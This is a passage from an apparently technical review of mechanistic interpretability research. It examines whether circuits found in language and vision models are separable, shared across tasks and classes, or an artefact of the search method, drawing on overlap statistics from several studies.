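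Merullo and colleagues chose the colour task because its strategy already looked similar to that of the name task, so the 78% overlap is not typical of two tasks. The overlap also shrank in larger models. Of the ten most important heads for each task, GPT2-Large shared five between the two tasks and GPT2-XL shared none. Several of the heads that matter for names in GPT2-XL still act as mover heads on colours, even though the model mainly relies on different heads for that function. Because a large model has many heads that can do the same job, it may use the same method on two tasks but rely on different heads. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reasonably argues that such studies establish that reuse can occur, but that one should presume neither reuse nor its failure in a new setting.

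### Ten string operations in one model

Mondorf and colleagues merged the circuits they found, which neither Lepori and colleagues nor Merullo and colleagues had done. They used a transformer with 58 million parameters that they trained themselves. Its encoder reads an instruction and its decoder writes the answer. The model learned ten operations on strings of symbols from about 83,000 examples, which included combinations of operations.

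Six of the operations take one string. Given A B C D, their correct outputs are:

- copy: A B C D
- echo: A B C D D
- repeat: A B C D A B C D
- reverse: D C B A
- swap: D B C A
- shift: B C D A

The other four take two strings and either join them or delete one.

Mondorf and colleagues also used continuous sparsification, but their masks selected neurons rather than weights, and they used mean ablation instead of zero ablation. They trained each mask to match the full model's predictions rather than the correct answers, which makes the search less likely to create an ability that the model lacks. Five searches for the prepend circuit with different random seeds found exactly the same neurons.

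They also checked the method on small transformers compiled from known programs, where it recovered every neuron. *CircuitTree* (2026), which merges circuits from a speech model, wrongly describes their experiments as limited to such toy models. The union results come from the trained network.

The circuits did their own tasks well by themselves. All six circuits for single strings scored above 0.94, on a scale where 1 means the same predictions as the full model. The circuits also tended to perform their own function when the instruction called for another. For example, the copy circuit scored 0.64 over the whole output when given swap instructions, but only 0.01 on the symbols where copying and swapping give different answers.

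The copy circuit was the smallest, and the other circuits contained most of it. The repeat circuit could copy with 90% accuracy and the echo circuit with 83%, but the copy circuit could do neither of their tasks. This is consistent with the model reusing a copying part inside the more complex operations. The circuits for reverse, swap and shift fit this explanation less well. Although they share more neurons with one another than most pairs do (Jaccard similarities of 0.36 to 0.42, against a usual 0.20 to 0.30), they perform worse on other tasks than the remaining circuits do.

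### What the merged circuits could do

Mondorf and colleagues then took unions of pairs of circuits and tested each union on several operations. Union is the only set operation whose output they tested, since they used intersection only to measure how much two circuits overlap. The table shows some of their results, with each union named in the order they merged the circuits.

| Union | Tested on | First circuit alone | Second circuit alone | Union |
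|---|---|---|---|---|
| repeat + reverse | echo | 6% | 0% | 78% |
| repeat + reverse | copy | 90% | 0% | 80% |
| swap + reverse | shift | 7% | 0% | 33% |
| swap + reverse | reverse | 27% | 96% | 45% |
| swap + repeat | reverse | 27% | 12% | 56% |
| swap + repeat | swap | 94% | 21% | 84% |
| swap + repeat | repeat | 0% | 86% | 0% |
| reverse + echo | reverse | 96% | 1% | 80% |
| reverse + echo | echo | 0% | 93% | 6% |
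| shift + echo | copy | 16% | 83% | 94% |
| shift + echo | shift | 95% | 0% | 56% |
| shift + echo | echo | 0% | 93% | 46% |

The first row best supports the separable view. Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit can do echo, but their union gets 78% of the examples right. The union of the swap and reverse circuits also gains some ability to do shift, though it fails two times out of three.

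Merging circuits can also cause large losses. Merging swap with reverse reduces accuracy on reverse from 96% to 45%. Merging swap with repeat completely removes the ability to repeat, and merging reverse with echo nearly removes echo. These losses are evidence against separability, because a self-contained reverse circuit should still reverse strings when the swap circuit is active beside it.

Part of the damage may come from the order of merging. Mondorf and colleagues keep the first circuit's averages, so repeat + reverse runs with averages from repeat examples. Merging in the other order would use averages from reverse examples. With zero ablation, the order would not matter.

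The second circuit therefore runs against a background it did not have during the search. In all three unions where the table shows results on both circuits' own tasks, the second circuit lost more than the first: repeat lost 86 points while swap lost 10, echo lost 87 while reverse lost 16, and echo lost 47 while shift lost 39. Mondorf and colleagues do not report results for the pairs in the opposite order, which would show how much of the loss comes from the background and how much from interference between the circuits.

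Combining useful parts also lowered accuracy in a different type of experiment, which did not use circuit masks. *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that amplifying one set of task-relevant internal features in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images and text, raised accuracy by 0.37 percentage points. Amplifying it together with a second relevant set lowered accuracy by 1.71 points. The effects are small, and amplifying features is not the same as keeping a circuit and ablating everything else.

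### Whether the union built anything new

As with CLIP, a union of circuits may simply restore enough of the full model to recover an ability that model already had. Mondorf and colleagues trained the full model on echo and shift, where it scores 99.9% and 99.2%.

This objection is hard to escape because each instruction in the task starts with the name of an operation. The searches for the repeat and reverse circuits used only examples of those two operations and left the model's weights unchanged, so the union could not have learned what the word "echo" means from either search. The model learned that during its original training, which means at least this part of the ability existed before the circuits were combined.

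Defenders of the separable view can reply that neither circuit could do echo alone, and that adding the reverse circuit supplied what the repeat circuit lacked. Even if the union only recovers an old ability, it uses neurons that the searches had selected for other operations, which would be a case of reuse.

Mondorf and colleagues did not trace how the union of the two circuits performs echo. They suggest that the second circuit shifts the first circuit's activations towards a region that fits one of the tasks the model can already solve, which would be closer to recovering an ability than to building a new one. Another possibility is that the two circuits complement each other. To repeat a string, the model must keep writing after it reaches the last symbol, and to reverse a string, it must fetch the last symbol first. Echo needs both, since the model has to continue past the end of the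 string and fetch the last symbol again. If the union worked like this, it would be a good example of two functions combining into a third.

The objection seems right about whether the ability is new. The reply is partly convincing about reuse, but it needs evidence that the reverse circuit in particular supplied what was missing. Mondorf and colleagues report no random baseline like the one in the CLIP test. Here, that baseline would add an equally large random set of neurons to the repeat circuit.

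The losses show that accuracy does not just rise with the number of neurons kept. The full model repeats strings with 94% accuracy and the repeat circuit with 86%, but the union of the swap and repeat circuits, which keeps more neurons than the repeat circuit, scores 0%. This counts against the simplest version of the objection, that keeping more neurons just brings a circuit closer to the full model. Accuracy depends on which neurons the union contains and what the missing ones are set to. This is also a problem for the separable view, because it means that one cannot predict what a union will do from what its circuits do.

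### Training a network to have separable parts

Separability may also depend on training. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained a small network to compute five functions of two binary numbers: $a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a+b)$. During training, they penalized the size of the weights in a way that pushes many of them to zero. They did not explicitly train the network to divide into modules.

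Afterwards they silenced the weights one at a time, measured the effect on each function, and collected the most important weights for each. Keeping only the weights for one function preserved much of the network's accuracy on it and reduced accuracy on the others. But some of this selectivity is built in, because each function has its own block of outputs and the selection covers the weights leading into them. A weight that feeds only the output for $ab$ cannot affect $a+b$, so a subnetwork for $a+b$ will tend to leave it out, however the rest of the network is organised.

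The hidden layers give better evidence. Shi and colleagues scored how concentrated the effects of the important weights were on single functions. In the deepest hidden layer, the median score at the end of training was 0.28 without the penalty and 0.88 with a fairly strong one. The first hidden layer stayed much less specialised. A penalty that, like ordinary weight decay, shrinks weights without pushing them to zero produced larger subnetworks that preserved their functions less well.

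These results suggest that separable parts can develop without a modular design, but ordinary training may produce them only weakly. They also suggest that a network can use its early layers for every function and still have separable, specialised parts in its later layers. If image models work the same way, two class circuits could have much in common near the input and still diverge near the output.

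Shi and colleagues also connected the extracted parts along new pathways and reconstructed $a(a+b)$ without retraining. This is closer to assembling a function from parts than taking the union of two masks is, because the researchers chose how the parts connect. But the network had already learned $a(a+b)$ during training, just as Mondorf and colleagues' model had learned echo. To show that joined parts can produce an ability the network never had, researchers would need to leave the combined task out of training, and neither team did.

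## The view that classes share most of their computation

Two class circuits might also combine well because they are mostly the same circuit. On this view, CLIP has one general pathway for recognising objects, and the zebra and church circuits both contain large parts of it. The union would then work because either circuit alone would work almost as well.

CLIP's readout makes this view plausible. The image encoder has no output reserved for zebras or churches. For an image vector $z$ and label text vectors $t_{\text{zebra}}$ and $t_{\text{church}}$, the choice between the two labels depends only on the sign of $z \cdot (t_{\text{zebra}} - t_{\text{church}})$. The text vectors stay the same whichever edges are active. If a circuit restores enough of $z$ for photographs of any object, the readout can distinguish these two classes or any others.

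Żukowska and colleagues' method of finding class circuits also favours shared edges. Their corrupted photographs lack the object, so an edge that carries the outline or texture of any foreground object has a different signal in the two runs, and the zebra search and the church search may both keep it. Comparing zebras with horses instead would have cancelled out much of what the two animals have in common.

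If this view is right, the zebra circuit should be fairly good at recognising churches, and the edges common to both circuits should do nearly as well as the union. Żukowska and colleagues describe neither test, so most of the evidence comes from measurements of how much computation classes share in other networks.

### Specialisation and reuse

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) treat specialisation (using different modules for very different functions) and reuse (using the same module for identical functions) as measurable matters of degree. They distinguish reuse from composition because a network could combine modules into a larger function and still contain two copies of the same module.

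They learn weight masks much as Lepori and colleagues did, but they either keep or remove each weight entirely throughout the search, because rescaling weights might change what the network computes. They mostly avoid drawing conclusions from overlap alone, since it is unclear how much overlap to expect. Instead, they remove the weights in a mask and measure which functions get worse.

They trained networks on two arithmetic tasks, both modulo 100. In the first task, the network either adds or multiplies two numbers. Both operations use the same inputs and outputs, and an extra input indicates which one to perform. In the second task, the network adds two separate pairs of numbers, and each pair has its own inputs and outputs. A network that shared weights according to function would use different weights for the two operations in the first task and the same weights for both additions in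 the second. The table gives average accuracies after removal, for an ordinary feedforward network and for an LSTM, which processes its input in several steps. Guessing would score about 1%.

| Task | Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on that function | Accuracy on the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply | Feedforward | Addition | 13% | 69% |
| Add or multiply | Feedforward | Multiplication | 17% | 20% |
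| Add or multiply | LSTM | Addition | 2% | 6% |
| Add or multiply | LSTM | Multiplication | 2% | 1% |
| Two additions | Feedforward | First pair | 20% | 94% |
| Two additions | Feedforward | Second pair | 21% | 92% |
| Two additions | LSTM | First pair | 2% | 100% |
| Two additions | LSTM | Second pair | 2% | 99% |

The results are almost the opposite of what sharing by function would produce. Adding and multiplying depend on many of the same weights, while the two additions hardly share any. When Csordás and colleagues edited a network so that both additions used the same hidden layers, they found nearly perfect sharing in those layers, so the method can detect reuse.

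They conclude that sharing depends more on where a function's inputs and outputs are than on what the function does. In the first task, the two masks overlapped less in the hidden layers than in the input and output layers, so there was some specialisation. But the multiplication mask had 3.8 times as many weights as the addition mask, so their Jaccard similarity could have been at most 1/3.8, or 0.26, even if the multiplication mask had contained the whole addition mask.

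Image classes resemble the first task, since they all share CLIP's pixel input and output vector. These results therefore predict substantial sharing between classes, especially near the input and the output. They also suggest that two class circuits may share edges simply because they begin and end in the same places, rather than because they use a general mechanism for recognising objects.

Sharing also depends on how full the network is. Csordás and colleagues trained one network to read handwritten digits in a series of tasks, scrambling the pixels differently for each task. A new first layer could undo the scrambling, so the later layers could have served every task. Yet each task shared less than 20% of its weights with earlier ones until the network ran out of free weights. CLIP may be closer to a full network because its one encoder has to recognise a huge variety of things, but that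 is a guess.

One of their experiments counts against both views. They trained networks on all kinds of combinations from SCAN, a dataset of commands such as "jump twice" that the network has to turn into a sequence of moves. They then learned a mask from examples in which "jump" never appeared in combination, although other commands did. If the network had a general routine for "twice", the mask would have kept it for the other commands, and "jump twice" would still have worked. But accuracy on combinations with "jump" fell sharply, in both an LSTM and a transformer. These networks behaved compositionally but relied on weights specific to particular combinations.

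### Weights that only one class needs

The most direct evidence against the shared view comes from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Csordás and colleagues learned a mask for all ten classes, then ten more masks, each without one class. If all classes used the same pathway, a mask learned without aeroplanes would still keep the weights used to recognise aeroplanes, because the network would also use them to recognise birds and ships.

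But accuracy on the missing class fell by 40–60% in a small convolutional network, while the other classes lost little. Changes to the output layer can't explain this, because that layer kept the mask found in the search on all ten classes. ResNet-110, a much deeper network, also lost a good deal of accuracy on the missing class. So the feature-detecting layers seem to contain weights that only one class needs.

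The networks' mistakes give some support to the view that classes share computation. Without the weights specific to aeroplanes, the small network tended to classify aeroplanes as birds or ships, probably because all three often appear against blue backgrounds. It still recognised a fair proportion of the aeroplanes.

The size of the drop may overstate how many weights are exclusive to a class. When a mask is trained on the nine classes other than aeroplane, every aeroplane prediction is a mistake, so training can reduce the error by removing weights that raise the aeroplane score. Some of those weights might also have been slightly useful for birds. The results for cats and dogs fit this explanation, since removing the weights for one improved accuracy on the other. The training method also matters. The small network was trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training,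 and accuracy fell less without it.

### How to read an overlap figure

Suppose two circuits each contain a random fraction $p$ of a network's elements. A given element is in both with probability $p^2$ and in at least one with probability $2p - p^2$. For large circuits, the expected Jaccard similarity is therefore about

$$\frac{p^2}{2p - p^2} = \frac{p}{2 - p}.$$

This is 0.05 for circuits that contain 10% of the elements and 0.33 for circuits that contain half of them.

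The difference matters for the largest comparison of class circuits. Andrade and Konkle (2025), in *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, extracted a circuit for each of the 1,000 outputs of AlexNet, an older convolutional network. They estimated each weight's contribution to an output from its activation and gradient, then removed the weights with the lowest estimated contributions until accuracy fell below a threshold. To test a circuit, they combined its score for its own category with the intact network's scores for the other 999. They subtracted false alarms, so a circuit that assigned every image to its own category would have scored badly.

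The circuits averaged 47.5% accuracy, compared with 52.3% for the whole network. Andrade and Konkle report this as 90.9% of the original accuracy, at an average sparsity of 45.3%. If sparsity means the share of weights removed, as it appears to here, a typical circuit keeps about 55% of the network's weights.

They plot the overlap between all pairs of circuits as a histogram and describe it only in words, saying that some categories have highly dissociable circuits but most have highly similar ones. They call this a "semi-modular neural code" with substantial sharing. But each circuit keeps 55% of the weights, and two random sets of that size would have a similarity of about 0.38. A typical similarity of 0.5, say, would therefore be much weaker evidence of sharing here than in a network where each circuit keeps only 10% of the weights.

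An overlap figure also needs an upper reference, such as the 0.6 to 0.8 between repeated searches for the same class in CLIP. One can place the similarity $J$ between two classes on a scale from chance to this ceiling:

$$\frac{J - J_{\text{chance}}}{J_{\text{same class}} - J_{\text{chance}}}.$$

If two CLIP circuits each contained 10% of the edges and had a similarity of 0.5, and the ceiling were 0.7, the result would be (0.5 − 0.05) / (0.7 − 0.05), or about 0.7. The circuits for the two classes would then share most of what circuits from two searches for the same class share. Żukowska and colleagues give the similarities between classes only in plots, so these numbers are only illustrative.

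The ceiling has to be measured with the same method and the same amount of data per search. When Csordás and colleagues repeated their search for the same pair of CIFAR-10 classes, the masks had an average similarity of 0.93. In CLIP, the similarity between circuits for the same class rose steadily as Żukowska and colleagues increased the number of photographs per search from 8 to 128, and it might well have risen further with more photographs.

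The formula for chance can also give too low a value, because it assumes that every element is equally likely to be in a circuit. Some searches nearly always pick the same kinds of element, whatever the task.

### Whole components and single neurons

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured overlap between circuits in five language models with roughly 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks include addition, Boolean logic, school science questions and the name-completion task of Wang and colleagues. They used EAP-IG, the faster gradient-based method that Żukowska and colleagues compared with their own, and repeated the analysis with relevance patching.

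They ran each search twice, once with whole attention heads and MLP blocks as the units and once with single neurons inside the MLP blocks. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the highest-scoring 10% of units. The task's circuit consists of the units selected for at least half the examples.

A median of 88.6% of an example's units belonged to the task's circuit when the units were whole components, and 3.9% when they were neurons. Li and Subramani call this measure reuse. Because it compares examples of a single task, it measures how consistent a circuit is from one input to the next, not reuse in the sense of Csordás and colleagues.

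To test whether circuits were also specific to their tasks, they set each circuit's activations to zero and measured the drop in accuracy on every task. For circuits made of whole components, removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did on average. For circuits made of neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. With mean ablation, the differences were 1.6 and 36.1 points.

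The result for whole components is close to what the shared view predicts, even though these tasks have less in common than two image classes do. Li and Subramani also split pairs of circuits into a shared part and the parts that only one task used. Removing the shared part did the most damage on every task except addition. In one of the Llama models, all six circuits shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head attended mainly to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attended to whichever words mattered for the task. The model may need these components for almost any task.

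Li and Subramani therefore object that Merullo et al. and Mondorf et al. treat shared components as evidence of a shared algorithm. The objection is fair against the raw 78% overlap that Merullo et al. found between two circuits, but weaker against their experiment on the inhibition heads, which tested directly whether the same heads did the same job in a second task.

Part of the overlap that Li and Subramani found follows from the size of the units. Gemma 2 2B, one of their models, has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks, so the top 10% contains about 24 components. On every task, nearly all of these were MLP blocks. Two random sets of 24 blocks out of 26 would share about 22 and have a similarity of 0.86, far above the 0.05 that the simple formula gives. Similarities between tasks in the two Gemma models ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. In these models, the overlap arises mostly because EAP-IG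 ranks MLP blocks highest on every task.

Tasks overlap more when the overlap is measured in larger units. Suppose a network's neurons come in blocks of 100, and each task uses a random 1% of all neurons. Measured in neurons, two tasks would have a similarity of about 0.005. But the chance that a block contains at least one neuron used by a given task is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%, so the similarity measured in blocks would be about 0.46, even though the tasks use almost entirely different neurons. The blocks in Gemma 2 2B have more than 9,000 neurons each. A real search scores a block by its total effect instead of checking for a single useful neuron, but a larger block still has more neurons that could contribute to that effect.

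Small units can cause the opposite error. If several neurons do the same job, a search may select one for one example and a different one for the next. The two examples then appear to use different circuits even if the model processes them the same way. A consistency of 3.9% may therefore understate how much computation the examples of a task share.

Circuits in CLIP are near the coarse end of this range because each edge carries the whole output of an attention head or an MLP block. Two classes can therefore share an edge while using different parts of its signal.

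### Superposition

Networks can fit several functions into one component because they can represent more features than they have dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as stripes or a pointed roof, and in the simplest picture each one has its own direction in the space of activations. A space with $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ perpendicular directions, so a network with more than $d$ features has to use directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

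Write a component's output as $a = \sum_i x_i f_i$, where $f_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, with length 1, and $x_i$ is how strongly the feature is active. A later component can read feature $j$ by taking the dot product with its direction:

$$a \cdot f_j = x_j + \sum_{i \neq j} x_i \,(f_i \cdot f_j).$$

The first term is the correct value and the second is interference from the other features. If three features are spaced 120 degrees apart in two dimensions, each pair has a dot product of −0.5, so a feature with strength 1 adds −0.5 to the readings of the other two. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, these errors can be much smaller, but there are many more of them. The total stays manageable as long as few features are active at once.

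Li and Subramani suggest superposition as one reason circuits overlap. If two tasks need different features from the same attention head, both of their circuits will include that head. The classes would then use the same components but wouldn't necessarily compute the same things there, so this explanation only partly supports the view that classes share most of their computation.

If networks use superposition, merging circuits should also cause interference. When a union of the church and tench circuits processes a photograph of a church, the tench edges add whatever features they pick up from it, and each of these can slightly disturb the readings that the church score depends on. These features are also active in the full network, but training adjusted its weights together, so some components may correct errors that others cause. A union may lack those corrections because the search for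 each circuit kept only what mattered for its own class.

On this view, a union of circuits should usually perform somewhat worse than the circuits do separately, and performance should fall further as more circuits are added. The drop should be smaller for two circuits that already share most of their features, because merging them adds few new ones. A union that works well could therefore consist of separate circuits that barely interfere with each other, or of two circuits that were already nearly identical.

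Li and Subramani built circuits in Gemma 2 2B using features as units. The features came from sparse autoencoders, additional networks that rewrite a model's activations as a small number of active features from a large set. These circuits were about as specific to their tasks as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent, at 17.3% on average against 9.4% for neurons in the same model. If superposition were the only problem, the feature circuits should have been both consistent and specific.

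The name-completion task suggests why. Removing the 256 features in the task's circuit left accuracy at 100%, but removing the top features for each individual example sharply reduced the probability of the right name. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between examples. Something similar could happen with image classes: many of the edges that recur across all photographs of tench may respond to the presence of an object, while the edges that identify a tench may depend on the photograph.

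### Pooled edges in CLIP

The strongest evidence within CLIP for the shared view is that many edges in the pair circuits also appeared in the pooled searches for both classes. But an edge enters a class's pool if even one search finds it. If searches are independent, an edge with a 10% chance of being found in each one has an 88% chance of entering one class's pool after 20 searches, and a 77% chance ($0.88^2$) of entering both pools. With only one search per class, the chance that both find it is 1%. The table repeats the calculation for edges with a real preference for class A.

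| Chance per search for A | Chance per search for B | Counted as shared after 20 searches each | In both circuits of a single pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 77% | 1% |
| 50% | 5% | 64% | 2.5% |
| 90% | 1% | 18% | 0.9% |

The edge in the second row is ten times as common in circuits for A as in circuits for B, but pooling would still count it as shared nearly two thirds of the time. The searches for a class all used the same limited set of photographs, so they were not fully independent, and the true percentages are probably somewhat lower.

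Unstable edges are common in CLIP. Żukowska and colleagues report that 34.5% of edges appeared in at least 90% of the searches for a class. This presumably counts only edges that appeared at least once, in which case about two thirds of the edges in a typical pool appeared in fewer than 90% of searches. Most edges that start at attention heads appeared in fewer than half.

The edges of a pair circuit are not a random sample of the pool, so these calculations don't measure how much pooling inflated the count. Both classes may use many of these edges in every search, which would make them genuinely shared. A stricter rule, requiring an edge to appear in at least half of the 20 searches for each class, would separate these from edges counted only because of pooling. An edge with a 10% chance of appearing in each search would almost never qualify.

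The overlap between dog breeds remains high under an even stricter rule that counts only core edges, the ones that every search for a class found. This is hard to reconcile with a single pathway that serves all objects equally. It fits better with a network in which more similar classes share more of their computation, so a union of two corgi circuits might succeed for a different reason than a union of a corgi circuit and a revolver circuit.

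## The view that circuits depend on how they are found

Both previous views treat a class circuit as a part of the network that a search uncovers. A third view holds that many different circuits would pass the same test, and that the search determines which one we find. The result may depend on the order in which the search tries edges, the images it uses, the signals it substitutes for missing edges and the score it is meant to preserve. If so, we learn little about how CLIP is organised from merging a zebra circuit with a church circuit. Two other searches would have returned circuits with different edges and a different overlap, and their union might have worked just as well.

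*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* summarises work by Méloux and colleagues (2025), who checked every possible circuit in small networks trained on Boolean functions. They found multiple circuits that made no errors, and the number grew dramatically with network size. Noise in the search can't explain this result, because the search was exhaustive.

### OR gates and AND gates

Suppose a component B raises the zebra score, and B switches on if it receives a signal from A₁ or A₂. Both A₁ and A₂ are active on the photograph with the zebra, and neither is active on the copy without it. A search like Vi-CD first removes the edge from A₁. The score doesn't change, because A₂ still switches B on, so the search drops that edge. When it then removes the edge from A₂, B switches off and the score falls, so the search keeps that edge. If it had started with A₂, it would have kept the edge from A₁ instead.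 Both circuits are perfectly faithful, but they share no edge into B.

If B needs both signals, as in an AND gate, removing either edge switches B off, so the search keeps both edges whatever order it tries them in. With an OR gate, the result depends on the search.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a third type, the ADDER gate, in which B receives the sum of its inputs. It also distinguishes two directions of testing, noising and denoising. Noising, which Vi-CD uses, starts from the clean run and replaces signals with corrupted ones, while denoising starts from the corrupted run and restores clean signals. The table shows what happens to B when one of two edges changes.

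| Gate | Noising one edge | Denoising one edge |
|---|---|---|
| OR | No change | B switches on |
| AND | B switches off | No change |
| ADDER | B's signal falls | B's signal rises |

A smallest faithful circuit therefore contains every edge of the AND and ADDER gates, but only one edge from each OR gate. Chen, Yang and colleagues use a simpler test for completeness than Wang and colleagues did, checking whether the model fails at the task once the circuit is removed. The smallest set of edges that passes this test contains every OR and ADDER edge, but only one from each AND gate. There can be many smallest faithful circuits. With ten OR gates of two inputs each, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the faithfulness test does not distinguish between them.

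According to Chen, Yang and colleagues, gradient methods do worse on OR gates. In the intact model, neither input to an OR gate matters by itself, so these methods miss both. The proposed remedy is to search by both noising and denoising. An edge found only by noising belongs to an AND gate, one found only by denoising belongs to an OR gate, and one found by both belongs to an ADDER gate. If one search is stricter than the other, some ADDER edges end up in the wrong group. Real components also send graded signals, so few will be pure gates of any type.

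### Two circuits that share 4% of their edges

OR gates explain why two searches might disagree about some edges. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked how much two searches can disagree. They worked mainly with GPT-2 Small, and their main example was the name-completion task of Wang and colleagues. They required each circuit to perform the task with every other edge set to zero, and they call such a circuit a sheaf.

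Their search gives each edge $e$ an adjustable number $l_e$ and learns which edges to keep. After finding one circuit with edges $R$, they ran the search again with a penalty for choosing the same edges:

$$L = L_{\text{fidelity}} + \lambda_s L_{\text{sparsity}} + \lambda_c L_{\text{complete}} + \lambda_o \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e).$$

The first three terms reward a circuit for doing the task, for using few edges, and for leaving the rest of the model unable to do the task. The last term pushes the search away from $R$. In this term, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $|E|$ is the total number of edges.

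This produced two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both gave the right name every time. Of the 2,351 distinct edges in the two circuits, they share 96, or 4.1%. Chen, Jin and colleagues describe this as close to chance. The overlap is very low, but it is about twice the 46 or so edges that two random sets of these sizes would share. On eight other tasks, including grammar tests and completing the documentation of a Python function, similar pairs shared 5% to 11%.

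They also tested each circuit's complement, which is all the edges the circuit leaves out. The complements chose the right name 46.2% and 45.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. This seems odd because the first circuit's complement contains 1,193 of the 1,289 edges in the second circuit, which chooses the right name every time by itself. Either the 96 missing edges are crucial, or the thousands of extra edges interfere with the rest of the second circuit.

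The paper's other results suggest that a few shared edges are crucial. When Chen, Jin and colleagues repeated the search 20 times, the circuits had about 930 edges each but only 11 in common, which they take as evidence that the circuits have no common core. But those 11 edges alone achieved over 90% accuracy, and three of them achieved 86.7%. Intersecting 20 circuits is also a severe test, because an edge with a 90% chance of appearing in each circuit has only a 12% chance of appearing in all of them. Random sets of this size would almost certainly have no edge in common.

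The three edges form a path from the input, through the first MLP block, to head 7 in layer 10 and then to the output. Wang and colleagues found that this head is one of two that lower the score of the correct name in the full model, so it is surprising to find it in a circuit that gets the name right. Plausibly, this works because the circuit includes only the head's value input, which determines what it copies, and not the inputs that determine which words it attends to. Without those, the head should spread its attention evenly over the sentence. If it lowers the score of every name it attends to, it will lower the score of the repeated name twice and that of the correct name, which appears once, only once. The circuit would then solve the task by counting names, while Wang and colleagues found that the full model uses a different method.

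Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that even these three edges are dispensable. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. When they split the task by the order of the two names, they found good circuits for each half that used none of the three. For the whole task, however, excluding all three left an average accuracy of 52.3%. So there is good evidence that no single edge is essential, but the claim that there is no common core looks too strong.

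The number of circuits that pass also depends on how strict the test is. Chen, Jin and colleagues ran another search method, Edge Pruning, with two objectives. The least similar pair of circuits had a Jaccard similarity of 0.064 when circuits only had to choose the right name, and 0.340 when they had to match the full model's predictions over the whole vocabulary. Vi-CD is closer to the looser objective because it tries to preserve only the score of one class.

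### The counting argument

Chen, Jin and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect many circuits. Suppose the effect of a circuit on the output is approximately the sum of separate contributions from the elements it keeps. If there are more possible circuits than distinguishable outputs, at least two circuits must produce nearly the same output. With $E$ removable elements, $s$ of which a circuit keeps, this is certain when

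$$\binom{E}{s} > \left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta} \right\rceil + 1\right)^{D}.$$

Here $B$ is the largest possible contribution of one element to any score, $\delta$ is the smallest difference that counts, and $D$ is the number of examples times the number of scores per example. The left side grows very quickly with the size of the model. Another condition of this kind ensures that the two circuits share few elements.

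But the right side grows very quickly with the number of examples. The proof counts each attention head and MLP block as one element, which makes 156 in GPT-2 Small. The left side therefore cannot exceed 2¹⁵⁶, while the right side is at least $2^D$, so the condition fails by the time there are 156 examples with one score each. A finer graph would allow more examples, but two circuits with the same output could still both be wrong. To conclude that both are right, the proof assumes that restricting the model to a circuit barely changes its scores, which is close to assuming that the circuit is faithful. The argument makes non-uniqueness plausible in large models, but the experiments are better evidence for it.

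### Whether different circuits behave differently

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which shares an author with *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, starts from the premise that searches return different circuits and examines whether the differences matter. It uses a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and has to continue with D. The words come from one of four frequency bands, from rarer to more common, or from a mixture of all four weighted by natural frequency. The researchers ran ACDC three times for each of these five conditions in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

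In every model, circuits from the same word-frequency band shared slightly more edges than circuits from different bands. Taken at face value, this suggests separate mechanisms for rare and common words. But in the largest model, repeating the search changed the circuit nearly as much as changing the words did. The average Jaccard similarity was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands.

The circuits also behaved alike within each band. A circuit from one search was about as accurate on another search's data as on its own, with average ratios between 0.990 and 1.017. But in the largest model, only 21–27% of a band's edges appeared in all three searches. Keeping only the edges common to all five conditions was much too strict, since in the largest model those edges retained only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Keeping edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at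 least 99% of the missing accuracy in every model except the smallest, which was poor at the task anyway. OR gates would produce this pattern, because when different searches keep different inputs to a gate, a strict intersection can lose both.

The paper also reports that edges specific to one band help the other bands almost as much, but this result is weaker than it looks. In the largest model, adding these edges to the common core raised accuracy by 75.6 points on their own band and 73.3 on the others. But the gain on their own band equals the whole gap between the core and the full circuit, and the paper says elsewhere that edges found in only one condition contribute almost nothing. The added set therefore probably contained everything outside the core, including edges shared by several bands, which would be expected to help those bands.

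The circuits were not completely interchangeable either. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on more common words, while circuits from the common bands scored 71.7% on rarer ones. The paper attributes the difference to size, since the circuits for rare words were larger and contained most of the edges of the others.

To check that these tests can detect separate mechanisms, the researchers trained small transformers to copy a word after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. In six of these models, direct ablations showed that the two rules relied on different groups of components, and the circuits found for the rules differed in structure and behaviour. This makes the negative result for word frequency more convincing.

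*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* is therefore a good reply to the claim that different circuits mean different mechanisms, at least when the circuits come from repeated, ordinary searches. It is a weaker reply when researchers deliberately search for alternative circuits. If the three-edge circuit in GPT-2 does count names, some of those alternatives may use a different mechanism.

### Twenty searches per class in CLIP

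In CLIP, the searches disagreed somewhat even without being made to differ. The 20 circuits that Żukowska and colleagues found for each class had similarities of 0.6 to 0.8, and only about a third of edges appeared in nearly all of the searches. Edges from attention heads were the least stable in both CLIP and the ordinary vision transformer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found something similar in language models, where 75–93% of the edges found for only one band involved attention.

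Żukowska and colleagues interpret this as real redundancy, where several partly overlapping circuits can do the same job, as with OR gates. They suggest thinking of a search as sampling from a distribution of plausible circuits. In their appendix, they also give a different explanation, that small random differences in which edges the search selects can build up as it proceeds.

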